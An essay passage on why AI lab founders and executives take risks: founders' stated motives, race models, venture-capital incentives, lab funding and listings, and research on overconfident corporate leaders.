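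Private emails from the time are better evidence of motive than speeches made years later, but Altman was writing to a rich potential backer who disliked Google's position in AI. Testimony at the 2026 trial needs more caution. Musk told the court that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that his own xAI was a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). The jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

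Anthropic's reasoning is similar. Amodei founded it in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. Dubach, a blogger who worked through a dozen of Amodei's interviews, describes a thesis that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded labs are at the frontier, and that such labs can compete on safety. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" and said it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

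The evidence for DeepMind is weaker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) quotes a 2023 statement, signed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, 13 years before he signed, so the statement may not reflect his reason for starting the company.

### How a careful builder could lower the risk

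On this view, the decision to start a lab should depend on how much the lab would change the danger from AI, not on the total danger. A founder who expects a 25% chance of catastrophe without her lab and 24% with it is, by her own estimate, reducing the risk.

To see where the one-point reduction could come from, let r be the probability of catastrophe if only the existing labs build. The new lab has a chance s of building the system that decides the outcome. If it does, the probability of catastrophe is c instead of r. The extra competition also hurries everyone, which adds an amount a to the danger whoever wins. The total with the new lab is

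sc + (1 − s)r + a.

This is lower than r when

s(r − c) > a.

Suppose the founder thinks the decisive system would carry a 25% risk if a rival built it and a 15% risk if her own lab did, and that her lab has a one-in-five chance of building it. Her carefulness then lowers the overall risk by two percentage points, to 23%. If the extra competition adds one point, the total is 24%.

A small change in these beliefs reverses the answer. If her lab's true risk is 22%, because she too will have to hurry, her carefulness removes only 0.6 points and the total rises to 25.4%. She would have made the world more dangerous while believing she had made it safer. Nobody can check any of the four numbers in advance, and two of them, her chance of winning and her carefulness, are things people tend to overrate in themselves.

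The unilateralist's curse applies here too, in a different form. Suppose that a new lab would add one percentage point of danger, and that potential founders' estimates of its effect have a standard deviation of one point. Each starts a lab if she thinks it would reduce the danger. As in the first example, each potential founder goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of ten does 82% of the time. The founders may all have a high p(doom), but they stand out for how little danger they think their own labs add. Their fear of AI is therefore a weaker counterexample than it looks, since a founder can fear the technology and still be too hopeful about her own effect on it.

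### Are the rivals really coming anyway?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., set off Britain's atomic bomb project. His reasoning was sensible given what he believed, but he had overestimated the German threat. By the time he realized this and left the Manhattan Project, the work could continue without him.

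The founders of AI labs have a better case on this point, since their rivals do exist. But people started some of those rival labs for the same reason. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI partly to counter DeepMind. Former OpenAI researchers set up Anthropic. In July 2023, Musk was starting xAI while warning that AI could wipe out humanity (Hagy, 2023). Each new lab made it more likely that AI would be built anyway, which strengthened the next founder's argument.

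Economic models suggest this could be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models identical labs competing as AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A lab that goes faster improves its chance of winning but bears only part of the added danger. In Gan's main example, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to serve their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays fixed, adding labs makes each one race harder. If each lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

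Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the model reproduced the assumed pace. The numbers illustrate how competition could work but don't measure how dangerous it is. In the model, every lab is also equally careful, which leaves out the founders' main claim. The model does support the worry that a, the danger from hurrying everyone, could be large.

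A founder who joins the race to be the careful one has to keep up with the other labs, and by hurrying, the new lab could lose much of the care that justified joining. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research on systems at each level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead could push otherwise responsible people to cut corners. Staying at the frontier also takes money. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way for OpenAI to raise what it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

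The founders can reasonably reply that staying out wouldn't achieve much either. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the common limit, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about a winner-take-all race. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally whoever caused it, the harm counts equally on both sides of each competitor's decision and cancels out, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't slow anyone down. But Tan's race has already begun. An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts before the race, and in it mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough compared with the advantage of going first. "Someone will build it anyway" is therefore a stronger defense for a lab that stays in the race today than for one that helped to start it.

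Anthropic would add that a frontier lab can study the most capable models, set an example that others have to match, and press for rules that apply to everyone. Amodei wrote in 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on limited measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible." If a leader keeps building because she fears less careful rivals, she should welcome a binding limit on every lab, including her own, as soon as one becomes possible, whereas a leader who wants the prize for its own sake would have reason to resist it.

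## How venture funding rewards risk-taking

A founder needs enormous sums of other people's money to build a frontier lab, whatever she believes about AI's dangers. Young technology companies usually get it from venture capital funds, which invest in exchange for shares. Law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that founders are cautious about the only company they have, and that investors, despite having so much at stake, often reward them for gambling with it.

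### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund raises money from large institutions, such as pension funds and university endowments, and spreads it across startups. Its managers typically charge 2% of the fund's capital each year and keep 20% of any profit, but they do not share the losses.

Fund managers who share in profits but not in losses have a reason to gamble. Suppose managers who keep 20% of profits can either turn a $100 million fund into $150 million for certain or take an even chance of $300 million or nothing. With the certain result, they keep $10 million of the $50 million profit. With the gamble, they keep $40 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $20 million. The gamble doubles their expected share, even though the fund's expected value is $150 million either way.

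Venture returns are also very uneven. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published data from one institution that had invested in many funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about 20 times the money invested, and the best in a top fund returned about 70 times. The top funds lost money on more of their investments than other funds did.

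A fund that divides its money equally among twenty companies still triples it if nineteen fail and one returns sixty times the investment. A company that doubles in value adds only 5% to the same fund, so a founder with a sound plan for modest growth has little to offer. One investor on the board of a startup called Trados wanted to sell it because he saw limited potential there and it took time he could have spent on companies that might become enormous.

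Spreading money over many risky companies makes the gamble nearly safe for an institution, but a founder can't spread her career the same way. Suppose each of the twenty companies has a 5% chance of a huge success, independent of the others. Each founder then has a 95% chance of failing, while the fund has a 36% chance of ending up without a single winner. For a pension fund that invests in ten such funds, and so in 200 companies, the chance of having no winner is less than 1 in 25,000.

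### Paying a cautious founder to gamble

Broughman and Wansley illustrate the conflict with an imaginary startup that needs $20 million, which investors provide in two rounds of $10 million. The founder has no other wealth. After the first round she chooses between a cautious plan and a risky one, and investors cannot control her choice by contract. The company then starts badly or well and finishes badly or well, which gives four equally likely outcomes. The table shows these outcomes in millions of dollars.

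| | Bad start, bad finish | Bad start, good finish | Good start, bad finish | Good start, good finish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's value, cautious plan | 12 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 33 |
| Company's value, risky plan | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Left with common stock, cautious plan | 5.5 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 59.2 | 23 |
| Left with common stock, risky plan | 0 | 30 | 0 | 130 | 40 |
| Left with preferred stock, cautious plan | 0 | 5 | 0 | 55 | 15 |
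| Left with preferred stock, risky plan | 0 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 35 |

The lower four rows show what remains after the second-round investors take their share. The first-round investors then take a fixed percentage of the remainder, which the table omits because it doesn't change which plan the founder prefers.

The risky plan is worth $17 million more on average. But the founder's first million matters more to her than her hundredth, so the model sets her utility, or satisfaction, at √x, where x is her payout in millions of dollars. Going from nothing to $4 million adds 2 to her utility, and so does going from $64 million to $100 million.

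Her choice depends on what kind of shares the investors hold. Common stock is the ordinary kind, and when the company is sold every share receives the same amount. With common stock, her average utility from the cautious plan is

(√5.5 + √11.5 + √15.8 + √59.2) / 4 ≈ 4.35,

while the risky plan gives

(√0 + √30 + √0 + √130) / 4 ≈ 4.22.

She chooses the cautious plan.

Holders of participating preferred stock first recover everything they invested, before the founder receives anything, and then take a percentage of the remainder as if they also held common stock. Here the investors collect the first $20 million. The founder's average utility is now 2.41 with the cautious plan and 3.86 with the risky one, so she chooses the risky one. As the table shows, she gets nothing under either plan when the company finishes badly, because even with the cautious plan the company is then worth no more than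 the $20 million owed to the investors. Since caution no longer protects her, even the most timid founder would do better with the risky plan.

She still accepts these terms because investors who expect the risky plan pay more for their shares. In the first round, they offer $700,000 for 1% of the company in preferred stock, compared with $230,000 in common stock. Her payout with preferred stock averages $30 million. Broughman and Wansley subtract about $17.3 million for the uncertainty, the amount she would give up for a guaranteed sum, and add $2 million for private benefits such as being her own boss, for a total of $14.74 million. The same calculation for common stock gives $12.71 million.

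Investors can improve the offer by letting the founder sell some shares early. Suppose they buy $2 million of her stock at a fair price if the company starts well. Her average payout is still $30 million. But if the company then fails, she has $2 million instead of nothing, which raises her utility by about 1.4. If it succeeds, she receives about $101 million instead of $103 million, which lowers her utility by only 0.1. The total benefit to her rises from $14.74 million to $17.20 million. Investors can also hint that they will arrange such a sale only if she has chosen the risky plan.

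This is a treatment effect, since the terms change the founder's behavior but not her temperament. It fits the experiments in which founders took about as much risk as managers when the odds were known. Selection plays a part too. Broughman and Wansley agree that venture capitalists prefer founders who tolerate risk. They also expect extremely cautious founders to refuse venture capital and finance their companies in other ways. The venture capitalist Josh Kopelman likewise says that some people don't want to build the kind of company venture capital is meant for.

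The example depends heavily on the founder having no other wealth. With a utility of √x and just $100,000 in savings, she would choose the risky plan even with common stock, since failure would no longer leave her with zero. A more risk-averse founder, with a utility of log x, would stay cautious even with $1 million in savings. Someone as rich as Musk would take the risk anyway. The bargain therefore matters most for founders who start without a fortune, such as researchers who leave a salaried job.

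### Evidence from real startups

Investors usually advise founders in private, so Broughman and Wansley rely on public advice and well-documented cases. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, recommends "blitzscaling", or growing as fast as possible even when that is wasteful. He tells founders to release products that embarrass them and to "let fires burn", meaning to ignore problems that don't threaten the company's immediate survival. But he accepts that some fields, such as synthetic biology, need tighter control of risk.

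The chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. He recalls that a venture capitalist on his board told him to aim for five times as many. The company later let unlicensed salespeople sell insurance, until regulators in Washington state investigated.

In 2015 the directors of the software company Good Technology declined an offer of $825 million because they expected a stock-market listing to value it at more than $1 billion. Even after poor results forced them to postpone the listing, a director from a venture firm refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. The chief executive, whose stock options would pay off only at a high price, agreed with him. That September BlackBerry bought the company for $425 million. The common shareholders received only $40 million and sued. A judge found it plausible that the directors' financial interests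 had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary", but the parties settled for $52 million before trial.

Broughman and Wansley chose these cases because they fit the theory, so the cases show that the mechanism can operate but not how common it is. They also all concern business risk, which can differ from danger to the public. A lab that spent most of its money on unproven safety research would be taking a large financial risk, while selling a dangerous model to a reliable customer could be financially cautious.

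### Investors as monitors

Since the 1990s, most economists who study venture capital have described investors as playing nearly the opposite role. In their account, a founder knows more about her company than investors do, and once she has their money she may work less hard or spend it on herself. Investors therefore pay in stages, sit on the board and replace her if she performs badly. Preferred stock acts as a test, since only a founder confident in her plan should accept terms that leave her with nothing if the company disappoints.

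The test may attract better founders, but it can't distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence. If a realistic founder refuses the terms and an overconfident one accepts, funding selects for founders who perceive less risk, even though investors are trying to protect themselves.

Some of the best evidence for monitoring comes from *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, a 2018 study by Ewens and Marx. They found that venture capitalists improved companies' performance by replacing founders, and that replacement made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely. They present this effect as causal, which matters because struggling companies are probably the most likely to change leaders, so a simple comparison could make replacement look harmful. But they measured commercial performance, which doesn't show whether a successful new chief executive is more careful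 than the founder or just better at growing the company.

Investors now monitor startups less than they used to. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startups whose boards they controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founding chief executives lost the post within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider after four years. One well-known firm, Founders Fund, has promised never to replace a founder.

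The usual explanation for lax monitoring is competition among investors. Cheap cloud computing may also have contributed, since it allows funds to make many small investments and give each little attention. But the economists Lerner and Nanda ask why funds would compete by giving up valuable oversight when they could simply pay more for the shares. Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price leaves the founder with more of the company and therefore more of the risk. In their example, a monitoring investor raises the founder's average payout from $30 million to $31.25 million, but the extra money is uncertain and she may lose her independence, so the offer is worth $14.70 million to her, slightly less than the $14.74 million from an investor who leaves her alone. They chose the numbers to make the two offers close, so the example explains why a founder might prefer lax investors but doesn't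 show that most do.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

The calculations so far count only what the founder and investors might gain or lose. Suppose the risky plan carries a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $5 billion of damage to outsiders. The company's average value falls from $50 million to $49.5 million, still far above the $33 million of the cautious plan, so the founder and investors have almost no reason to change their minds. But outsiders face an expected loss of $50 million, so the combined value for everyone is slightly negative.

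More generally, the cautious plan is better for society when the expected harm to outsiders (the probability of the accident times the harm it would cause) exceeds the extra value that the risky plan creates for the company, which is about $17 million here. Neither the probability nor the size of that harm affects the payout to the founder or investors, except through the small chance that they lose the company itself. A court could order the company to pay, but only up to what it owns, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Broughman and Wansley leave harm to outsiders out of their equations, though they warn that some harms will appear after the investors have sold their shares and that some companies will be unable to pay.

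An AI catastrophe would be different in that founders and investors could be among the victims. Each would then count the loss of her own life, as in the earlier rule, but the contract would still give her no financial reason to count the loss of anyone else's. Spreading money over 200 companies also wouldn't protect investors from a disaster that destroyed all of the companies at once.

### Who paid for the frontier labs

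OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Musk was one of its main donors. In 2019 it created a commercial arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to restrain the appetite for huge results, but it would hardly have affected a typical venture fund, since the best investment in Dixon's top funds returned about 70 times. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and much more later. In 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a round of up to $40 billion, and OpenAI replaced the capped shares with ordinary ones.

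Anthropic had some unusual early investors. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the first. Tallinn has funded research on the dangers of AI for many years. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also invested early, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money to AI safety research. FTX collapsed in 2022 after taking billions of dollars from its customers, and Bankman-Fried later said that he "wasn't spending any time or effort trying to manage risk" at FTX. His worry about AI evidently didn't make him cautious in general. Institutional investors bought bankrupt FTX's roughly 8% stake in Anthropic in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the share marketplace Augment.

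Investors who worry about AI's dangers may value a lab's carefulness as well as its profits, which could weaken the usual pressure to gamble. But they could supply only a small part of what a frontier lab now spends. Amazon and Google became Anthropic's largest outside backers. Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after its stock-market listing, all in shares that generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on Anthropic reaching agreed milestones, much as a venture fund pays in stages.

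Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't earn money from AI labs in the way a venture fund does. Anthropic describes them as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon and Google also sell computing power to the labs, so they can profit from a lab's spending even if its shares do poorly. They need a single spectacular winner less than a venture fund does, but they benefit when a lab trains larger models and serves more customers. Sales through cloud marketplaces like theirs brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A backer without votes can still have considerable influence over a company that relies on it for both computing power and customers.

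Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power could encourage gambles. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's listing documents, puts them at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion the company had in hand. Shareholders receive only what is left after a company meets its fixed obligations, just as the founder in the example received only what was left after the first $20 million. If the obligations are large enough, moderate success is worth little to shareholders.

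Before it became part of SpaceX, Musk's xAI raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and state investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and in 2025 it also raised $5 billion of debt. Lenders gain nothing extra if a company does spectacularly well, so they prefer borrowers who avoid risk. But debt can make shareholders more willing to take risks, because they keep whatever remains after the company repays the loan.

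Some newer labs fit the venture model better. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. It had no product and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. Andreessen Horowitz also led a $2 billion round in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati had started months earlier. A company that will probably earn nothing but might build the most valuable technology in history is an extreme version of what venture funds look for. Sutskever's plan shows that such a bet doesn't require rushing products to market.

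Venture capital had much less to do with the other leaders' posts. DeepMind raised some before Google bought it in 2014, but has since relied on Google's money. Venture capitalists did choose to back Zuckerberg, but that was two decades ago and for a social network, and Meta now pays for AI out of its advertising business. Liang didn't need venture capital because he had his hedge fund.

### From private funding to the stock market

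The largest American labs have begun to replace private investors with public shareholders. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic broke that record on November 19. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public at $83 a share and was raising another $26 billion privately from buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its shares opened at $111.50, valuing it at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when its valuation was $852 billion. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not yet decided on the timing. Alphabet and Meta have been public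 for many years, while DeepSeek remains private.

Going public removes one source of pressure in Broughman and Wansley's model. Preferred stock normally becomes common stock at that point, so investors no longer get their money back before the founder receives anything. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners' non-voting shares have the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public. The founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, which limits what impatient shareholders can demand.

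A high share price also puts pressure on leaders, because it depends on enormous future profits. Constantin notes that one research firm thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. If the present business would justify only about that much, most of the price is a bet on future growth, and a leader who slowed down would disappoint investors. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He adds that the documents mention existential risk only briefly and leave any general slowdown to the industry as a whole.

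Fear of extinction has little effect on what a rational investor will pay for shares. Weeks before the listing, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. An investor who valued the company at $2 trillion assuming humanity survives would lower her valuation to $1.8 trillion if she put the chance of extinction at 10%. She might not lower it at all, since extinction would make every other investment worthless too. A sharply rising share price therefore doesn't show that buyers think the technology is safe.

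Going public also makes it easier for insiders to sell their shares. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. In the model, an early sale makes a risky plan easier for the founder to bear. But it could have the opposite effect on a lab leader who worries about catastrophe, because once she has enough money in safe investments, she can also afford to slow down.

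## Why companies promote overconfident managers

Some investors want a founder to take big risks. An established company that doesn't want risk-takers at the top may still end up with them, just by promoting the managers with the best results.

Suppose 1,000 managers are equally good. Their results follow a bell curve around the same average, but 200 of them take risks that double the spread. The company promotes anyone whose result is more than two standard deviations above the average, using the cautious managers' standard deviation. A cautious manager has a 2.3% chance of that. For a risk-taker, the same threshold is only one standard deviation above her average, so her chance is 16%. About 32 risk-takers and 18 cautious managers are promoted, so risk-takers make up 20% of the candidates but 64% of those promoted.

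A higher bar makes the effect stronger. Risk-takers would be 33% of the winners if the bar were one standard deviation above average, and 93% if it were three. They can do well even when their gambles are bad for the company. If risk-taking lowered their average result by half an ordinary standard deviation, they would still be 54% of the winners at the original bar. When the averages are equal, the gambles also put 32 risk-takers among the 50 worst results, but a study of successful leaders would not include them.

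If luck is independent from year to year, judging managers on their average results over four years instead of one leaves risk-takers with the same share of the top 5%, because averaging halves the spread for everybody. A board could learn who had been taking more risk by also looking at how much each manager's results varied from year to year.

### Why a sensible board might do this

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, modeled this contest for the top job. All the managers dislike risk, but the overconfident ones underestimate how risky their projects are, so they take bigger gambles than they realize. The board sees how much each manager's project earned, but not her ability, the risk she took or whether she is overconfident. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020) explain in *Behavioral Corporate Finance* that the board has to infer ability from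 earnings, so its best rule is to appoint the manager whose project earned the most. That rule favors overconfident managers because their results are more extreme.

Promoting a manager with good results can be reasonable even if the board doesn't know whether she is cautious or a risk-taker. Suppose a manager's result is the sum of her ability and her luck. Ability has a standard deviation of one point, as does a cautious manager's luck, but a risk-taker's luck has a standard deviation of three. The best estimate of a manager's ability is her result multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from ability. A result three points above average therefore suggests an ability 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 points above average if she is cautious, and 3 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.3 points above average if she is a risk-taker. In both cases, the board does better by promoting her than by choosing at random.

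The same logic applies to every earlier promotion. Guenzel and Malmendier suggest that biased managers may therefore become more common at higher levels of management. Only about 0.002% of the American labor force holds the top job at a listed company.

A board may also want some overconfidence. Like a startup founder, a chief executive has too much riding on one company to take as much risk as its shareholders would like. Overconfidence can correct this because, in the earlier investment rule, x* = m/(rσ²), underestimating the variance σ² offsets a high risk aversion r. Suppose the chief executive is twice as risk-averse as her shareholders. The last column of the table shows how much her choice is worth to them, after allowing for their own risk aversion, as a share of the most they could get.

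| Variance she perceives | Her investment, compared with the shareholders' ideal | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| The true variance | Half | 75% |
| Half the true variance | The same | 100% |
| A third | One and a half times | 75% |
| A quarter | Double | 0% |

Shareholders do best with an executive who estimates risk at half its real level, but one who estimates it at a quarter eliminates the whole gain. In Goel and Thakor's model, too, overconfidence raises the company's value only up to a point, and the board fires both the most timid and the most overconfident chief executives. In *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011) also found, in a large sample of departures, that boards were more likely to force out chief executives with low or high optimism than moderately optimistic ones.

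If the investment also endangers outsiders, the cautious executive whom shareholders find disappointing may come closer to the best amount for everybody.

Some boards might pick an overconfident candidate even if they could measure overconfidence. In a model by Gervais and colleagues that Guenzel and Malmendier describe, moderate overconfidence benefits shareholders, so a company hires for it and adjusts pay accordingly. Overconfident candidates are also drawn to fast-growing companies, which can offer pay that is worth a lot if the share price rises sharply and little otherwise. Such pay appeals most to someone who overestimates how much value she can create.

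### When a bigger success is a weaker sign of skill

Promoting the top performer is no longer the best rule if luck is uneven enough. The table shows which kind of manager is likely to have produced each result if one in five managers in the example with ability and luck is a risk-taker.

| Result, in points above average | Chance that the manager is a risk-taker | Average ability, in points above average |
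|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.61 |

A manager with a result of 5 is less able, on average, than one with a result of 2. Hardly any cautious managers get a result as high as 5, so a manager who does is almost certainly a risk-taker who got lucky.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu reached a similar conclusion in 2012 with a model in which success breeds more success, as when people listen to a song because others do. Small early differences due to chance can then grow until they outweigh differences in merit. The very top performers are those whose success grew fastest this way, and the second tier has the highest average merit. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) explain the model and illustrate this result with 8,297 acts on the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 did no better than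 about 40th to 45th, on average, with their next single. Those that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects.

Forecasting may be closer to what a technology leader does. Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so a sensible forecaster seldom predicts one, while someone who overreacts to every hint predicts them often and is occasionally right. Their data included three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the Wall Street Journal. Forecasters who had been spectacularly right against the consensus were the worst over the long term, according to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

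### Measuring confidence by stock options

To test any of this on real executives, most researchers use a measure of overconfidence that Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate devised. Companies often pay executives in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive's wealth already depends too much on her company, so once an option has become valuable, she should usually use it, sell the shares and spread the money across other investments. Malmendier and Tate classified a chief executive as overconfident if the share price rose more than 67% above the fixed price and she still kept options she was free to use.

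The measure is appealing because it rests on what executives do with their own money. But an executive might keep her holdings because she knows something good about the company that outsiders don't, or because selling would look disloyal. Estimates of how many chief executives are overconfident also vary widely. Li and Tong, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, cite a share of 34% in one sample, based on executives' options, and 75% in another, based on a count of how the business press described them.

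Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option-based measure of overconfidence with personality assessments. A consulting firm had assessed more than 2,600 candidates for management posts, 67 of whom later ran public companies. The nine who held their options too long by Malmendier and Tate's standard scored lower than the rest on general talent and on traits including calmness under pressure, analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism. Kaplan and colleagues connect this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that less competent people tend to overrate themselves more because they can't see their mistakes. They also conclude that the option measure captures something distinct from low ability. Nine people is a very small sample, but if the result holds, overconfident managers who reach the top have less talent than their rivals,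 as the arithmetic of promotion would predict.

### Whom boards choose

Banerjee, Dai and colleagues ran the most direct test of the promotion theory in *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020). They collected data on 3,188 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1994 and 2011, and on 8,016 executives who had been at those companies for at least a year. They compared each new chief executive with the colleagues the board passed over. This rules out explanations based on differences between companies, such as a booming share price that makes everyone's stock options look attractive.

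If a company chose at random among four plausible internal candidates, each would have a 25% chance of getting the top job. A candidate whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had a chance of about 30%. The effect was strongest where directors sat on several other boards and where anti-takeover rules protected directors and executives from removal. Banerjee and colleagues think such boards put less effort into telling luck from skill. An executive may also keep her stock options because she expects the top job, in which case the expected promotion would explain her apparent confidence.

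An advantage of 30% against 25% is far smaller than in the opening example, where risk-takers were seven times as likely to be promoted. Real boards know more about candidates than one number, and they look for other qualities. But if the same 1.2-to-1 advantage recurred at four promotions in a row, a confident manager would be about twice as likely as a cautious one to reach the top, and by then few cautious colleagues would be left to compare her with.

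Boards choose successors differently after firing a chief executive. Li and Tong studied 1,063 successions, of which 356 followed a firing and 707 a retirement, and classified executives as overconfident, rational or diffident based on their stock options. After a retirement, the successor tended to be the same type as the outgoing chief executive, but after a firing the successor was typically rational, whatever type the fired executive had been. The published version, *Who shall succeed?* (2022), reports that boards also leaned toward rational successors in a recession or when the company changed its strategy. Li and Tong conclude that boards can recognize overconfidence and correct for it when they want to. However, share prices tend to fall before a firing, which leaves executives with fewer valuable options to hold on to and could make a successor look more rational than she is.

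Correction was weaker when the new chief executive was promoted from within the company. Li and Tong suspect that chief executives surround themselves with people who think as they do. Guenzel and Malmendier report supporting evidence, an estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief. A board that wants a more cautious leader may therefore find few cautious candidates among the executives her predecessor appointed.

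None of these studies shows where the confidence came from. *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection* (Rau, Wu and Ieong, 2025) treats exposure to toxins in the womb as an accident that can change people's attitudes to risk before their careers begin. Companies disproportionately promoted exposed managers to chief executive from within. Before these promotions the companies had expanded capacity and stretched their short-term finances, and both changes unwound afterward. As chief executives, the exposed managers borrowed more and bought more unrelated businesses, with poorer returns. This pattern reversed when an exposed chief executive died suddenly.

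Polluted places tend to be poor, and growing up poor could also affect someone's attitude to risk, but the results held after Rau and colleagues allowed for social and economic conditions at birth. They think their findings fit overoptimism better than overconfidence. They treat the two as separate traits, whereas many other studies count one as a form of the other. The most important finding for the selection of leaders is that some of the performance before promotion was achieved in ways that reduced later performance, so a board that saw only the expansion would have mistaken it for skill.

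Boards reward traits besides boldness. Guenzel and Malmendier describe work by Kaplan and Sorensen on the same consulting firm's assessments, in which candidates with better interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired, although aggressive, fast-moving executives did better in the job. These boards seem to have given too much weight to agreeableness.

### Why experience doesn't cure it

Chief financial officers can be overconfident despite years of responsibility and a job that consists of judging financial risk. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey repeatedly asked them for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The study's abstract, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *CFO Overconfidence*, reports that across nearly 7,000 forecasts over six years, the return fell inside the range only 38% of the time. Because the CFOs were all predicting the same market, a few volatile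 quarters could account for many of the misses, but the gap between 80% and 38% is very large.

This is overprecision, and it can make rare events seem far too unlikely. If returns follow a bell curve and the forecasts were centered correctly, the ranges were only about two-fifths as wide as they should have been. A forecaster this overprecise would put the chance of a return at least two standard deviations below average at less than one in a million, when the true probability is 2.3%. A leader can greatly underestimate the probability of catastrophe if she is this sure about what determines it, such as how a new system will behave.

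Feedback may not do much to correct overconfidence. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2023) studied about 230 managers of food and drink stores who competed for a quarterly bonus and learned their exact rank each time. The researchers asked each manager to predict their next ranking and compared the prediction with what their past rankings implied. By this test, 48% were overconfident and 21% underconfident. Managers with long experience were just as likely to be overconfident as those with less.

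The managers also had to recall a ranking they had received two months before. Those who had come near the top remembered it accurately. The rest made many errors, mostly in their own favor, and the managers with the most flattering memories were especially likely to make overconfident predictions. Huffman and colleagues think people want to protect a good opinion of themselves and do so partly by misremembering. Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, but they hired fewer assistant managers and gave their staff less discretion.

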